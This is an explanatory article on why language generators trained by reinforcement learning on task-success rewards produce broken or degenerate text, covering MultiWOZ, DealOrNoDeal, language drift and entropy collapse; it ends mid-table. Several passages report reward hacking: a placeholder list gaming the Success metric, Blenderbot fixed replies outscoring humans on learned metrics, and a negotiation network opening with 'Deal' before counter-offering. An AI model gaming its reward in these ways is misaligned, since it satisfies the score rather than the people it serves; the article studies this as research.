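# Why language generators trained on task success produce broken text, and whether explicit structure or frozen modules prevent it

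## Language generators, task rewards and the measures used

A language generator is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers usually train it first to imitate human text. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the network writes something, a program or a person scores it, and an update makes high-scoring output more likely. A task reward is a score that depends only on achieving a goal, such as completing a booking, winning points in a negotiation or giving a correct final answer. Because a task reward does not measure the quality of the wording, training on it can raise the score while the sentences become incoherent.

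*Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) includes an example of degenerate text, which is repetitive, ungrammatical or incomprehensible output, whatever reward it earns. The paper's network answers travellers' questions about trains, hotels and restaurants. In one conversation, the traveller has just named a day of departure and a latest time of arrival. After reinforcement learning, the network's reply begins "[train_id] is leaving [value_place] on [value_day] on [value_day]" and ends "on [train_id] [train_id] [value_count] [train_id] leaving". The bracketed terms are normal placeholders for names and numbers from a database. By the benchmark's count, this network satisfied the user in 79% of dialogues, up from 61% before reinforcement learning.

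### Learning to write by imitation

Networks of this kind have two parts. An encoder reads the conversation so far and turns it into a set of numbers. A decoder starts from those numbers and writes the reply. At each step the decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, one token is the outcome of that step, and this token becomes part of the input to the next step. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, or in logarithms a sum:

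$$\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is the reply, $T$ is its length in tokens, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before $y_t$, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. Supervised training by maximum likelihood adjusts $\theta$ to maximize this sum over the human replies in the training data. The network receives a recorded conversation and the first few words of the human reply, and training raises the probability of the word that the human wrote next. The decoder is given no grammar rules. It learns word order (its implicit language model) only from this training, in the same weights that determine what to say.

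The networks in the early experiments were tiny by present standards. Zhao and colleagues' decoder for travel dialogues was a recurrent network with 150 hidden units. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) used 128 units to model bargaining dialogues without pretraining, so the network learned all its English from a few thousand short negotiations.

A model trained to imitate negotiators will, at best, negotiate as well as the average one. Lewis and colleagues found their imitation-trained model fluent but too willing to compromise, so they added a second training stage.

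### Reinforcement learning on text

To apply reinforcement learning, researchers treat writing as a sequence of decisions. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the standard version. The state is the prompt plus every token written so far, and the action is the next token. The reward is zero until the end-of-sequence token, when the whole reply receives its score. Zhao and colleagues call this word-level reinforcement learning because every token is a separate action.

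The technique is older than the dialogue experiments. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) applied it with a reward that measured word overlap with a human reference text. That reward still encouraged the network to use human wording, which a task reward does not do.

Training repeats a short cycle: sample a reply from the network, score it, and change the weights. The rule for the change is the policy gradient, in its simplest form the REINFORCE algorithm:

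$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right]$$

$J(\theta)$ is the network's average reward with weights $\theta$, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts $x$ and over replies $y$ sampled from the network. $R(x,y)$ is the reward for the reply and $b(x)$ is a baseline. The other symbols are as before.

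The sum on the right is the gradient from maximum likelihood training. So the policy gradient also trains the network by imitation, but of its own samples, each weighted by its reward. Every token in a reply gets the same weight, so if a reply containing a stutter succeeds, the update reinforces the stutter too.

The baseline reduces noise. Scores in the bargaining game run from 0 to 10, so without a baseline every reply that scored above 0 would become more likely, and good replies would gain on mediocre ones only because their increase was somewhat larger. Over a limited number of samples, chance can outweigh that difference. Lewis and colleagues therefore subtract the running average of past rewards. If the average is 5, a game that earned 8 gets a weight of +3 and a game that earned 2 gets −3, which makes its tokens less likely. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) recommends subtracting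 the expected reward for the particular prompt instead.

Subtracting a baseline $b$ does not bias the gradient estimate, and *ResT* (2025) includes a short proof. For a given preceding text, the average of $b\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$ over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, equals $b$ times the gradient of the sum of those probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

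In dialogues, the score may arrive only after many turns. Lewis and colleagues multiply the reward by 0.95 for each token between a choice and the end of the dialogue, so later tokens receive more of the credit. The model must still learn what may be hundreds of word choices from a single score. Zhao and colleagues list this as a second weakness of word-level training, in addition to the damage to the language.

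### DealOrNoDeal

Much of the evidence comes from two collections of human dialogues. Lewis and colleagues built one of them, DealOrNoDeal, around a bargaining game. Two players see the same pool of five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and must divide it by typing messages to each other. Each has private values for the items, and the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. In one game the pool held four books, two hats and a ball. One player valued only the hats, at 5 points each, while the other valued each book at 1 point and each hat and the ball at 2. The first took both hats for 10 points, and the second took the rest for 6.

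When one player signals that they have a deal, both separately state what they think it is. If the statements conflict, both score zero. After ten turns, players may also end the negotiation without a deal and score zero. The researchers collected 5,808 dialogues from crowd workers, covering 2,236 combinations of items and values. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns, with under eight words per turn, and the human players averaged 6 points.

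During reinforcement learning, the network played against a frozen copy of the imitation-trained model. The researchers report that updating both sides led to divergence from human language. The task reward is the network's score at the end of the game, so it measures success against one simulated opponent, whose weaknesses a person may not share.

### MultiWOZ

*MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) is a larger and more practical collection of 10,438 typed conversations between a tourist and a clerk at an information centre. Crowd workers played both parts. The tourist had written instructions, such as to find a four-star hotel in the centre, book it for three people and get the reference number, and the clerk could search a database. The topics are restaurants, hotels, attractions, trains, taxis, hospitals and police, and one conversation may cover several.

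Most systems learn from a version of the data in which placeholders such as [restaurant_phone] replace names, numbers and addresses. The network writes the placeholder and a separate program can fill in the value later, so the network does not have to memorise phone numbers. In the variant of the task relevant here, the network also receives the belief state, a correct summary of what the user has asked for so far, which the researchers take from the clerk's recorded searches.

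MultiWOZ came without a simulated tourist, so Zhao and colleagues devised a way to do reinforcement learning without one. They draw a recorded dialogue at random and have the network write a reply at each of the clerk's turns. Each time, the network sees the original conversation up to that point, with the human clerk's replies instead of its own. They then score the whole set of generated replies for success and apply the policy gradient. *Structured Fusion Networks for Dialog* (Mehri, Srinivasan and Eskenazi, 2019) uses a similar procedure.

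This arrangement is easy to run and repeat, but the system's replies don't change the rest of the conversation. The recorded user can't get confused, ask for a repetition or hang up. If the network writes nonsense at turn three, its input at turn four is still the original conversation, with a human clerk's competent reply in place of the nonsense. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that even a sensible reply may not fit the recorded user's next turn. In its example, the system asks which area of town the user prefers, and the user answers "Expensive would be great" because the original clerk had asked about price.

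Cheng and colleagues replaced the recording with a simulated user who responds to what the system writes. One model's success rate rose from 85.4% to 91.0% with the simulated user, so testing against a fixed recording can underrate a competent system as well as overrate an incoherent one. It also doesn't check the finished sentence, because scoring happens before the placeholders are filled in.

### Measuring the wording

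Perplexity measures how surprising human test text is to a model:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(w_i\mid x_i,\,w_{<i})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the human replies, $w_i$ is one of those tokens, $w_{<i}$ are the tokens before it in the same reply, and $x_i$ is the conversation before the reply. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step, and lower perplexity means closer to human usage. A rise during reinforcement learning is a warning sign of bad grammar, but not proof of it. Lewis and colleagues note that it may also reflect different decisions about what to say, since a model that bargains harder will assign lower probability to a human's concessions.

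Reward and perplexity can rise together, so Zhao and colleagues plot them against each other in a language constrained reward curve. For each perplexity limit, the curve shows the best reward that any saved version of the model reached under it. They also count the different replies a model uses across the bargaining tests, as a simple check for repetition.

Cheng and colleagues apply perplexity in reverse, using a separate language model, GPT-2, to measure how predictable the system's own replies are. Lower scores are supposed to be better, but a low score can mean that the text is fluent or merely bland. The human clerks' replies scored 1.44, while those of an imitation-trained system scored 0.79, because people write with more variety.

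BLEU, a measure from machine translation, scores the overlap of word sequences between generated text and a human reference, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. MultiWOZ has only one reference for each reply, although a clerk could answer most questions in many acceptable ways, so scores are low and erratic. Cheng and colleagues found that 4,686 of 7,372 replies scored below 1 in a system with an average BLEU of 19.47. BLEU is therefore a poor way to compare two decent systems, but a fall in the average from 19 to 1 is too large to dismiss.

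### Measuring success

Two further measures are based on the user's goal over a whole MultiWOZ dialogue. The Inform rate is the share of dialogues in which the system offered a suitable place or train for every topic the user raised. The Success rate is the share in which it also gave every detail the user wanted, such as a phone number or postcode.

A script computes both from the placeholders, and Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, work through a case. A user wants a cheap Chinese restaurant, with its address and postcode. Four restaurants in the database qualify. The system's second reply contains a name placeholder, which counts as an offer, so the script searches the database using the belief state and finds three restaurants, all of them among the four. The offer is a match. The same reply contains an address placeholder and the next one a postcode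 placeholder. Nothing is outstanding, and the dialogue is a success. (The search was limited to the town centre, a detail that came from the recorded clerk and from neither the user nor the system.)

The words between the placeholders played no part in that verdict. Suppose the system had instead answered every message, including the final thank-you, with this:

> [value_name] [value_phone] [value_address] [value_postcode] [value_reference] [value_id]

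The name counts as an offer, the address and postcode meet the two requests, and the dialogue succeeds as before. The other placeholders cover what other users might want. Wu, Alnuhait and colleagues (2023), in *Using Textual Interface to Align External Knowledge*, used this same list as the reply at every turn of the test dialogues and scored it with the standard script. Given the correct belief state, the list scored 92.5% on Inform and 92.3% on Success, compared with 93.7% and 90.9% for the human clerks' replies.

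Wu and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop reporting both rates until something better exists, but *Pretraining the Noisy Channel Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2021) cites earlier evidence that the automatic measures correlate well with human judgement. These positions are compatible because, among systems that all write ordinary sentences, the one that mentions the right details is probably more helpful. However, the correlation can't be relied on once a training procedure optimises the rate itself.

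Comparing figures from different papers also requires care. Human replies score 82.3% on Success in Zhao and colleagues' results but 90.9% under Nekvinda and Dušek's standardised script, and that gap is as large as many claimed improvements.

To rank systems by a single number, researchers use a combined score:

$$\text{Combined}=\text{BLEU}+0.5\times(\text{Inform}+\text{Success})$$

Wording affects the combined score only through BLEU, on which good systems of the period scored around 20. The rest of the formula can contribute up to 100 points. Wu and colleagues' list of placeholders would score 92.4 even with a BLEU of zero. In Mehri and colleagues' comparison, Zhao and colleagues' network, which produced the train reply, has a BLEU of 1.4 and a combined score of 81.19, compared with 85.05 for the imitation-trained baseline, which wrote readable English.

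## How a success reward damages wording

The list of placeholders that scored 92.3% on Success shows that the metric doesn't always penalize bad wording, but it doesn't explain why training would produce bad wording. A network that already writes readable English could learn to find better trains and keep writing that way without losing reward. So something must also move the network away from English, and the likely cause is how training applies a single score to individual words.

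### Credit for every word

The policy gradient reinforces a stutter along with the rest of a successful reply, and reinforcement learning on large models does the same. One popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several replies to one prompt and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. The difference, divided by the spread of the group's rewards, is the reply's advantage. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that every token in the reply has this same advantage.

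Stutters also occur in failed replies, where the update makes them less likely. If a stutter has no effect on success, these increases and decreases cancel out over enough samples. Equal credit therefore changes the wording at random rather than favouring stutters, and nothing in a task reward reverses those changes. Lewis and colleagues trained on 4,086 simulated negotiations with one score each, so a word could easily become more likely only because it happened to occur in a few good games. Since far more word sequences are broken than well formed, a random change to the wording will usually damage it.

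### Why placeholders multiply

The movement gets a direction when a particular word earns the reward. Take a reply of five words, and suppose the dialogue succeeds if at least one of them is the placeholder for a phone number. To keep the sum simple, let each position produce the placeholder independently with probability $p$. Then

$$P(\text{success})=1-(1-p)^5$$

With $p=0.1$ the reply succeeds 41% of the time, and with $p=0.5$ it succeeds 97% of the time. The slope of the success rate, $5(1-p)^4$, is positive for every $p$ below 1, so the gradient raises the placeholder's probability at all five positions, including the ones where an English sentence needs a verb or a preposition. As a side effect, the placeholder repeats more often. Only 8% of replies contain it more than once at $p=0.1$, but 81% do at $p=0.5$.

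The pressure weakens as training goes on. At $p=0.1$, at least one of the other four positions contains the placeholder only 34% of the time, so writing it at the fifth makes a large difference. At $p=0.5$, that figure is 94%, and another copy adds little. But the pressure never turns negative, so nothing removes the extra copies.

A better solution is to write the placeholder exactly once, in the right place, with certainty, which earns the full reward with a normal sentence. A real decoder could learn this because each word it writes depends on the words before it. But the reward gives five phone numbers in a row the same score as one, and the decoder uses one set of weights for every position, so an update that makes a placeholder more likely after "is" may also make it more likely after "on". Zhao and colleagues' reply about trains, which repeats the day and gives several train numbers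 in a row, looks like the result.

### No reward for stopping

A decoder ends a reply by choosing an end-of-sequence token, which competes with every other token at each step. In the example above, a ten-word reply with $p=0.1$ succeeds 65% of the time, compared with 41% for five words. Stopping early therefore lowers the expected reward, since there is no penalty for length.

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained one network to write English messages for another. The messages became excessively long because the training didn't reward the writing network for ending them, and it tended to send the same token repeatedly. The researchers capped each message at the length of the French sentence the network was translating. This kept the measurements usable, but the network still wasn't rewarded for finishing a sentence.

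Length can also go to the opposite extreme. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes a model rewarded for its own certainty about each token. This is not a task reward, but like one, it does not take length into account. In one configuration, replies grew from 7,290 tokens to about 8,100, close to the maximum, while in two others they shrank to under 1,400. Accuracy rose briefly in all three and then fell.

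### Why likely words become likelier

A policy gradient can only reinforce what the network samples. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) analysed this limit in networks that had already learned by imitation, in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. Such a network puts most of its probability on a few words at each step. Researchers typically draw between 1 and 20 samples in each context, so other words rarely appear. When rewards are positive, the update makes the initially probable words more probable, even if a less probable word would be better. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect.

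One way to measure it is by entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{w}p(w)\log p(w)$$

Here $p(w)$ is the probability that the next token is $w$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the network always picks the same token, and it grows as probability spreads more evenly across tokens. Unlike entropy, perplexity depends on human text. During reinforcement learning, entropy can fall while perplexity rises, because the network concentrates probability on fewer tokens and assigns less to the words people use.

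Choshen and colleagues first simulated a single word choice, with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens and starting probabilities from a real translation network. The one correct token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens most likely at the start earned 1, and the rest earned nothing. Over 100,000 updates, the entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001, so the simulated network almost always chose the same token. The correct token became the most likely only if it had started in second place. This is a serious limit because in about half of the contexts where the real network's first choice was wrong, the correct word ranked fourth or lower.

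The effect can occur even when the reward carries no information. Suppose a generator chooses between two words, one with probability 0.9, and every sample earns the same positive reward. Each sample of the likely word raises that word's score slightly, and each sample of the other word lowers it by nine times as much. Since the likely word is sampled nine times as often, the average change is zero. But a short run of samples often contains only the likely word, which raises its probability and makes the other word rarer in the next run. When Choshen and colleagues applied a single update with a constant reward to 10,000 starting distributions, average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85.

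They then trained a full German–English translation system with BLEU as the reward. Average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82 and BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. A constant reward of 1 for every output, which gives no information about which translations are good, raised BLEU almost as much, to 30.72.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, confirmed the sharpening but disputed the conclusion about the reward. The average probability of the most likely token rose in every version of the policy gradient they tested. But when they adapted a translation system to a new kind of text, a real reward raised BLEU from 20.35 to 22.62, and to 24.53 with an average-reward baseline, while a constant reward brought no notable gain. On the kind of text the system was already trained on, none of the rewards raised BLEU by much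 more than half a point, which may be why Choshen and colleagues saw no difference. So the network does learn from the reward, but the sharpening happens anyway, and a baseline doesn't prevent it. The most likely token gained slightly more probability with a baseline than without one.

### Entropy collapse in large models

Much larger networks show the same sharpening, now usually under the name of entropy collapse. The evidence comes mainly from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the final answer to, say, a mathematics problem is correct. In 2025, *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* reported that entropy dropped sharply early in training in run after run, unless the researchers intervened. It traced the drop to a covariance, which Chen and colleagues write for whole replies as

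$$H(p_{\text{new}})-H(p_{\text{old}})\approx-\operatorname{Cov}_{y}\big(\log p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x),\,A(x,y)\big)$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the network's probabilities before and after an update, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a sampled reply and $A$ is its advantage. If the replies that were already likely also earn more, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. If unlikely replies earn more, entropy rises. After good imitation training the likely replies tend to be the better ones, so the covariance stays mostly positive and entropy keeps falling.

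Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that tokens with a positive advantage, the ones in successful replies, mainly cause the collapse in entropy. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) adds the qualification that reinforcing a low-probability token raises entropy, while penalising one lowers it. Low-probability tokens are rarely sampled, though, so most of the reinforcement goes to tokens that were already likely. This is essentially Choshen and colleagues' argument, confirmed on models with billions of weights.

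In large-model training, clipping is a further cause, which was absent from the 2019 experiments. GRPO and similar methods use it to limit how far one round of updates can usefully move a token's probability. With the common limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before its reinforcement stops, but one with probability 0.01 can only reach 0.012. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of clipping from that of the reward by training on random rewards. Entropy fell in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. It stayed roughly constant in an untrained network, whose probabilities are nearly uniform, so the effect depends on the uneven probabilities that a model learns from text. After 360 training steps with genuine rewards on school mathematics problems, a 3-billion-weight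 Qwen model gave one token at least 99% probability at 86% of generation steps, up from 63%.

The collapse is common but avoidable. *The Entropy Mechanism* argued that models gain performance by losing entropy, so progress ends when the entropy runs out. Jin and colleagues used an adjustable bonus to keep a 7-billion-weight model's entropy near its starting level, and its accuracy on competition problems ended higher than without the bonus. Park and colleagues removed the upper clipping limit, which raised the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts from 53.5% to 58.5%, while average accuracy stayed about the same. Ordinary training still tends to collapse, however. *STARE* (2026) describes replies to the same prompt becoming nearly alike, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a model with a narrower range of outputs finds fewer new successes, so training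 reinforces an even narrower set.

Random rewards are a modern counterpart to Choshen and colleagues' constant reward. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), they raised one Qwen mathematics model's score on a standard test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse in the same comparison, although Chen and colleagues found gains in Llama. Researchers disagree about whether the gains come from clipping, test questions in the training data or the strength of the starting model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that some runs improved without clipping, so clipping can't be the whole explanation.

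A network that gives the same well-formed answer every time has zero entropy, so low entropy does not imply degenerate text. Large models start from fluent text, so sharpening mostly makes them monotonous, although some do write unreadable reasoning. Sharpening is more harmful in a small network whose wording is already getting worse. Once a placeholder becomes the most likely token where it doesn't belong, the network samples it more often there, and each success makes it even more likely.

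### A partner with weaknesses

The damage described so far comes from the update rule. The other source is whatever assigns the reward, which may accept behaviour that a person would not. Lewis and colleagues tested their bargaining networks against both a simulated partner and people, which allows a direct comparison.

They had frozen the partner because the language diverged from human usage when both networks changed. They give no measurements of that divergence. It probably occurred because two networks that change together can settle on any code that gets them a deal. As a second precaution, they made one imitation update on human dialogues after every four reward updates. With both precautions, the wording held up fairly well. Perplexity on human test messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and few of the people who later played against the networks seemed to realise they were talking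 to a machine.

The strategy performed less well. The table gives average scores out of 10, with the opponent's score second, and counts failed negotiations as zero. "Rollouts" means that the network drafts ten possible messages before each turn, simulates five continuations of each, and sends the message with the best average result.

| Network | Against the simulated partner | Against people | Deals reached with people |
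|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the score by 1.7 points against the simulated partner but lowered it by 0.4 against people. The score in deals that people accepted rose slightly, from 6.2 to 6.4, but people accepted fewer deals. Lewis and colleagues found that the goal-driven networks tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. The simulated partner, trained to imitate fairly cooperative humans, often gave in, while people preferred to walk away with nothing.

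The network that combined both methods also tended to open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer. In the human dialogues, such openings usually come at the end, when the other side has stopped haggling. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the network had learned this association and used the phrase to get its offer accepted. Each sentence is grammatical, but "Deal" no longer means that there is a deal. Human players found these messages frustrating.

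### The French–English–German game

Lewis and colleagues avoided most of the drift, so their figures give little evidence of how far it can go. Lee and colleagues set out to measure it. In their game, one network reads a French sentence and writes an English message, and a second network reads only the message and writes a German sentence. The first network's reward is the log-probability the second assigns to the correct German translation. The second learns by ordinary supervised training on the messages it receives, so both networks change.

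This arrangement is useful because every sentence has a correct English version. The networks never see it during the game, but the researchers can use it to score the messages. German BLEU measures success at the task, and English BLEU measures how far the language has drifted. Both networks were small recurrent networks with 256 hidden units. They first learned to translate from transcripts of TED talks, and then played the game with captions from a collection of 30,000 images.

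Reward training raised German BLEU from 16.30 to 24.51 but cut English BLEU from 27.18 to 12.38. Lee and colleagues also tried two additions to the reward. One was the log-probability of the message under a separate English language model, which measures how plausible the message is as English. The other, which they call grounding, was a score from a model that matches captions to pictures, and it measures how well the message fits the image that the French caption describes. The table gives the results, averaged over three runs for the reward-trained networks.

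| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Before the game, combining several English drafts | – | 16.95 |
| First network fixed, second trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task reward and images | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task reward and language model (WikiText-103) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Task reward and language model (MS COCO captions) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
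| Task reward and language model (Flickr30k captions) | 24.85 | 27.60 |
| Task reward and language model (all three) | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| All rewards (WikiText-103) | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| All rewards (MS COCO captions) | 26.24 | 27.86 |
| All rewards (Flickr30k captions) | 25.99 | 27.82 |
| All rewards (all three) | 24.75 | 28.08 |
| Direct French–German translation | – | 30.73 |

When the first network is fixed, its English can't drift, but German BLEU still reaches 22.37. Adapting only the second network to captions therefore achieves about 6 of the 8 points gained with the task reward. Letting the English change added another 2 points but lowered English BLEU by 15.

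Every version with a language-model reward scored higher in German than the version without one. If the broken English had been an efficient private code for earning the task reward, holding the network close to normal English should have lowered the German score. The higher scores fit better with the idea that training drifted into poor wording and the task reward did not correct it.

For a French caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the network trained on task reward alone wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". The message repeats "table" and omits "man". The second network still produced a German sentence about an older man looking at a table, though it changed the jacket to a shirt. The message is about as long as the French sentence, which suggests that it ended only because it hit the length cap.

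With the task reward alone, the messages left out many small grammatical words. Lee and colleagues measured how often a word in the English reference also appeared in the message. The rate was 22% for "to", 36% for full stops and 57% for determiners such as "the". Adding a language-model reward raised these to 55%, 84% and 72%. It barely changed the rates for nouns (38% to 39%) or verbs (17% to 18%), which improved only when the reward also included images, to 43% and 26%. The comparison doesn't include the network before the game, so it shows how the rewards differ but not how far each rate had fallen. The pattern still makes sense, because the second network can produce correct German articles without seeing English ones, so the first gains little reward by writing them.

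One network also began using "punk" to mean "child". For a caption about a child sitting on a rock, it wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and its partner translated this into correct German, with the word for child. The network used "punk" 15 times in 35 captions whose English reference contained "child". Nothing in the training data connected the two words, so the pair must have established the new meaning during the game. This requires a partner that adapts, because a frozen one would have kept translating "punk" as "punk", and the first network would have gained nothing by using it for a child.

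A language model gives only limited protection against this kind of drift, since "a punk is sitting on a rock" is plausible English. With the language-model reward, Lee and colleagues saw fewer switched meanings, and none once they also added images. The network trained with only the language-model reward also overused common tokens and put quotation marks at the ends of captions, because they are frequent in the text that language models learn from. The language model gave its messages a slightly higher probability than those of the network trained with both the reward and images, but they were further from the correct English.

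Images alone helped little, with English BLEU at 14.20, so a network can keep more of the meaning and still lose the grammar. Adding images to a language model raised English BLEU by 1.1 to 2.0 points, but separate runs varied by up to 1.9 points, so the size of this gain is uncertain. Lee and colleagues found the gain statistically significant, but their test compared sentences from one typical run of each kind, so it doesn't account for differences between runs. The language model itself added 9 to 13 points, well beyond that variation.

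### When the reward does judge the reply

If the only problem were that a success reward doesn't measure wording, a reward based on the reply's quality should solve it. *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues, 2022) tried such rewards, using automatic metrics whose scores agree reasonably well with human ratings. Most were neural networks that read a conversation and a reply and estimate the reply's quality. Each metric was used to train Blenderbot, then one of the best available chatbots, on three collections of everyday conversation.

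Blenderbot typically converged on copying parts of the conversation, filling a fixed template with words from it, or giving the same reply to every message. With the MAUDE metric and one of the collections, it always replied, "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" That reply averaged 0.985 out of a maximum of 1, while human-written replies averaged 0.898.

The sentence about the car is good English, and so were the fixed replies for every metric except ATT, a network trained to tell human replies from machine-written ones. In one collection, its average score was 0.813 for a string of exclamation marks, asterisks and swear words, and 0.0024 for human replies. With the other metrics, Blenderbot kept its grammar but stopped responding to what the other person had said, which is a different failure from the one under a task reward.

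To look for weaknesses, Deriu and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and reported the run with the highest reward, so the examples are closer to the worst case than to the average. But the weaknesses are not hard to find, since on the collection that produced the reply about the car, repeating the conversation back scored higher than the human replies on five of the six metrics.

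## The implicit language model inside the decoder

Mehri and colleagues trace broken wording to the decoder's implicit language model, its knowledge of which words usually follow which. They call the rest of what the decoder learns its policy, meaning how it chooses what to say for a particular input. In their image captioning example, the implicit language model overwhelms the policy. Once the decoder has written "giraffe", it may finish the caption as "a giraffe standing in a field" whatever the picture shows.

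They credit this idea to *Diverse Image Captioning via GroupTalk* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2016), which mentions neither giraffes nor an implicit language model. Wang and colleagues addressed the problem of captions that all sound alike. Their starting network described one parked aircraft in three nearly identical ways, two of which differed only in whether they ended with "tarmac" or "runway". They blamed maximum likelihood training, which pushes a network towards the most common pattern in human captions. Their closest example to the giraffe is a hypothetical network that writes "a dog is chasing a man" for every image.

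*Cold Fusion* (Sriram, Jun and colleagues, 2017), a paper on speech recognition, says that a decoder "learns an implicit language model" from its training text, and that this takes up capacity the decoder could use for the task.

### Habit and input

A simple identity separates the two kinds of knowledge:

$$\log p(w\mid h,c)=\log p(w\mid h)+\log\frac{p(w\mid h,c)}{p(w\mid h)}$$

Here $w$ is the next word, $h$ is the words written so far, and $c$ is the context (the picture or conversation the decoder is responding to). The habit term, $\log p(w\mid h)$, measures how likely $w$ is to follow $h$ when the context is unknown. The input term, the logarithm of the ratio, measures how much $c$ raises or lowers that probability.

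Suppose a decoder has written "a giraffe standing in a", and the picture shows a giraffe on a road. Over all pictures, the next word is "field" with probability 0.6 and "road" with probability 0.02. This picture multiplies the probability of "road" by 15, to 0.30, and that of "field" by 0.75, to 0.45. The picture therefore raises the odds of "road" against "field" by a factor of 20, but "field" was 30 times as probable to begin with, so a decoder that always picks the most probable word still writes "field".

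A strong habit isn't a fault in itself. If the photograph were too dark to make out, "field" would be the best guess. The fault in this example is the input term, which is too weak given that the road is in plain view. A network that was certain the photograph showed a road would multiply the word's probability by 50.

### One set of weights

The identity holds for any decoder, but it doesn't mean that a decoder has two parts. The habit term is an average of the decoder's ordinary predictions over all the contexts that could accompany the words so far:

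$$p(w\mid h)=\sum_{c}p(c\mid h)\,p(w\mid h,c)$$

No separate weights store this average. *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about speech recognisers. In a single network, knowledge of sounds and knowledge of word order depend on the same parameters, although earlier methods had treated each as having its own.

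A simplified decoder shows what this does to a reward. Let the score of each word be $a_w(h)+b_w(c)$, where $a_w$ depends only on the words so far and $b_w$ only on the context, and let the usual softmax function turn the scores into probabilities. Then

$$\frac{\partial \log p(w\mid h,c)}{\partial a_w}=\frac{\partial \log p(w\mid h,c)}{\partial b_w}=1-p(w\mid h,c)$$

If the decoder writes "road" at probability 0.30 and earns a reward, the gradient on each part is 0.70. The reward came from matching this picture, but half of the adjustment goes to $a_w$, which also makes "road" more likely after the same words for every other picture. A real decoder mixes the two parts more thoroughly, so it is even less likely to keep them separate.

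Imitation training has the same side effect, but whenever "road" becomes too common, the many human captions that say "field" lower its probability again. Without that correction, if a placeholder earns a reward in most conversations, the increases in $a_w$ add up and the decoder writes it more and more often.

### Dull replies and broken replies

To explain other researchers' results, Mehri and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning will probably concentrate on improving the policy and "un-learn the implicit language model". This is the opposite of the giraffe problem, in which the captioning decoder relies too much on its implicit language model. Yet they also write that the giraffe problem appears in dialogue models after reinforcement learning, so they use one name for two opposite failures.

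A formula that Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) proposed in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* can describe both. They wanted to stop chatbots from answering "I don't know" to everything. Their method chooses the reply $y$ that maximises

$$\log p(y\mid c)-\lambda\log p(y)=(1-\lambda)\log p(y)+\log\frac{p(y\mid c)}{p(y)}$$

The right-hand side is the earlier decomposition applied to a whole reply, with an adjustable weight on habit. Habit has full weight at $\lambda=0$ and none at $\lambda=1$, where only the input term remains. The table applies this to the giraffe example and adds "roads", an ungrammatical candidate that fits the picture.

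| Next word | Habit, $p(w\mid h)$ | Effect of the picture | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
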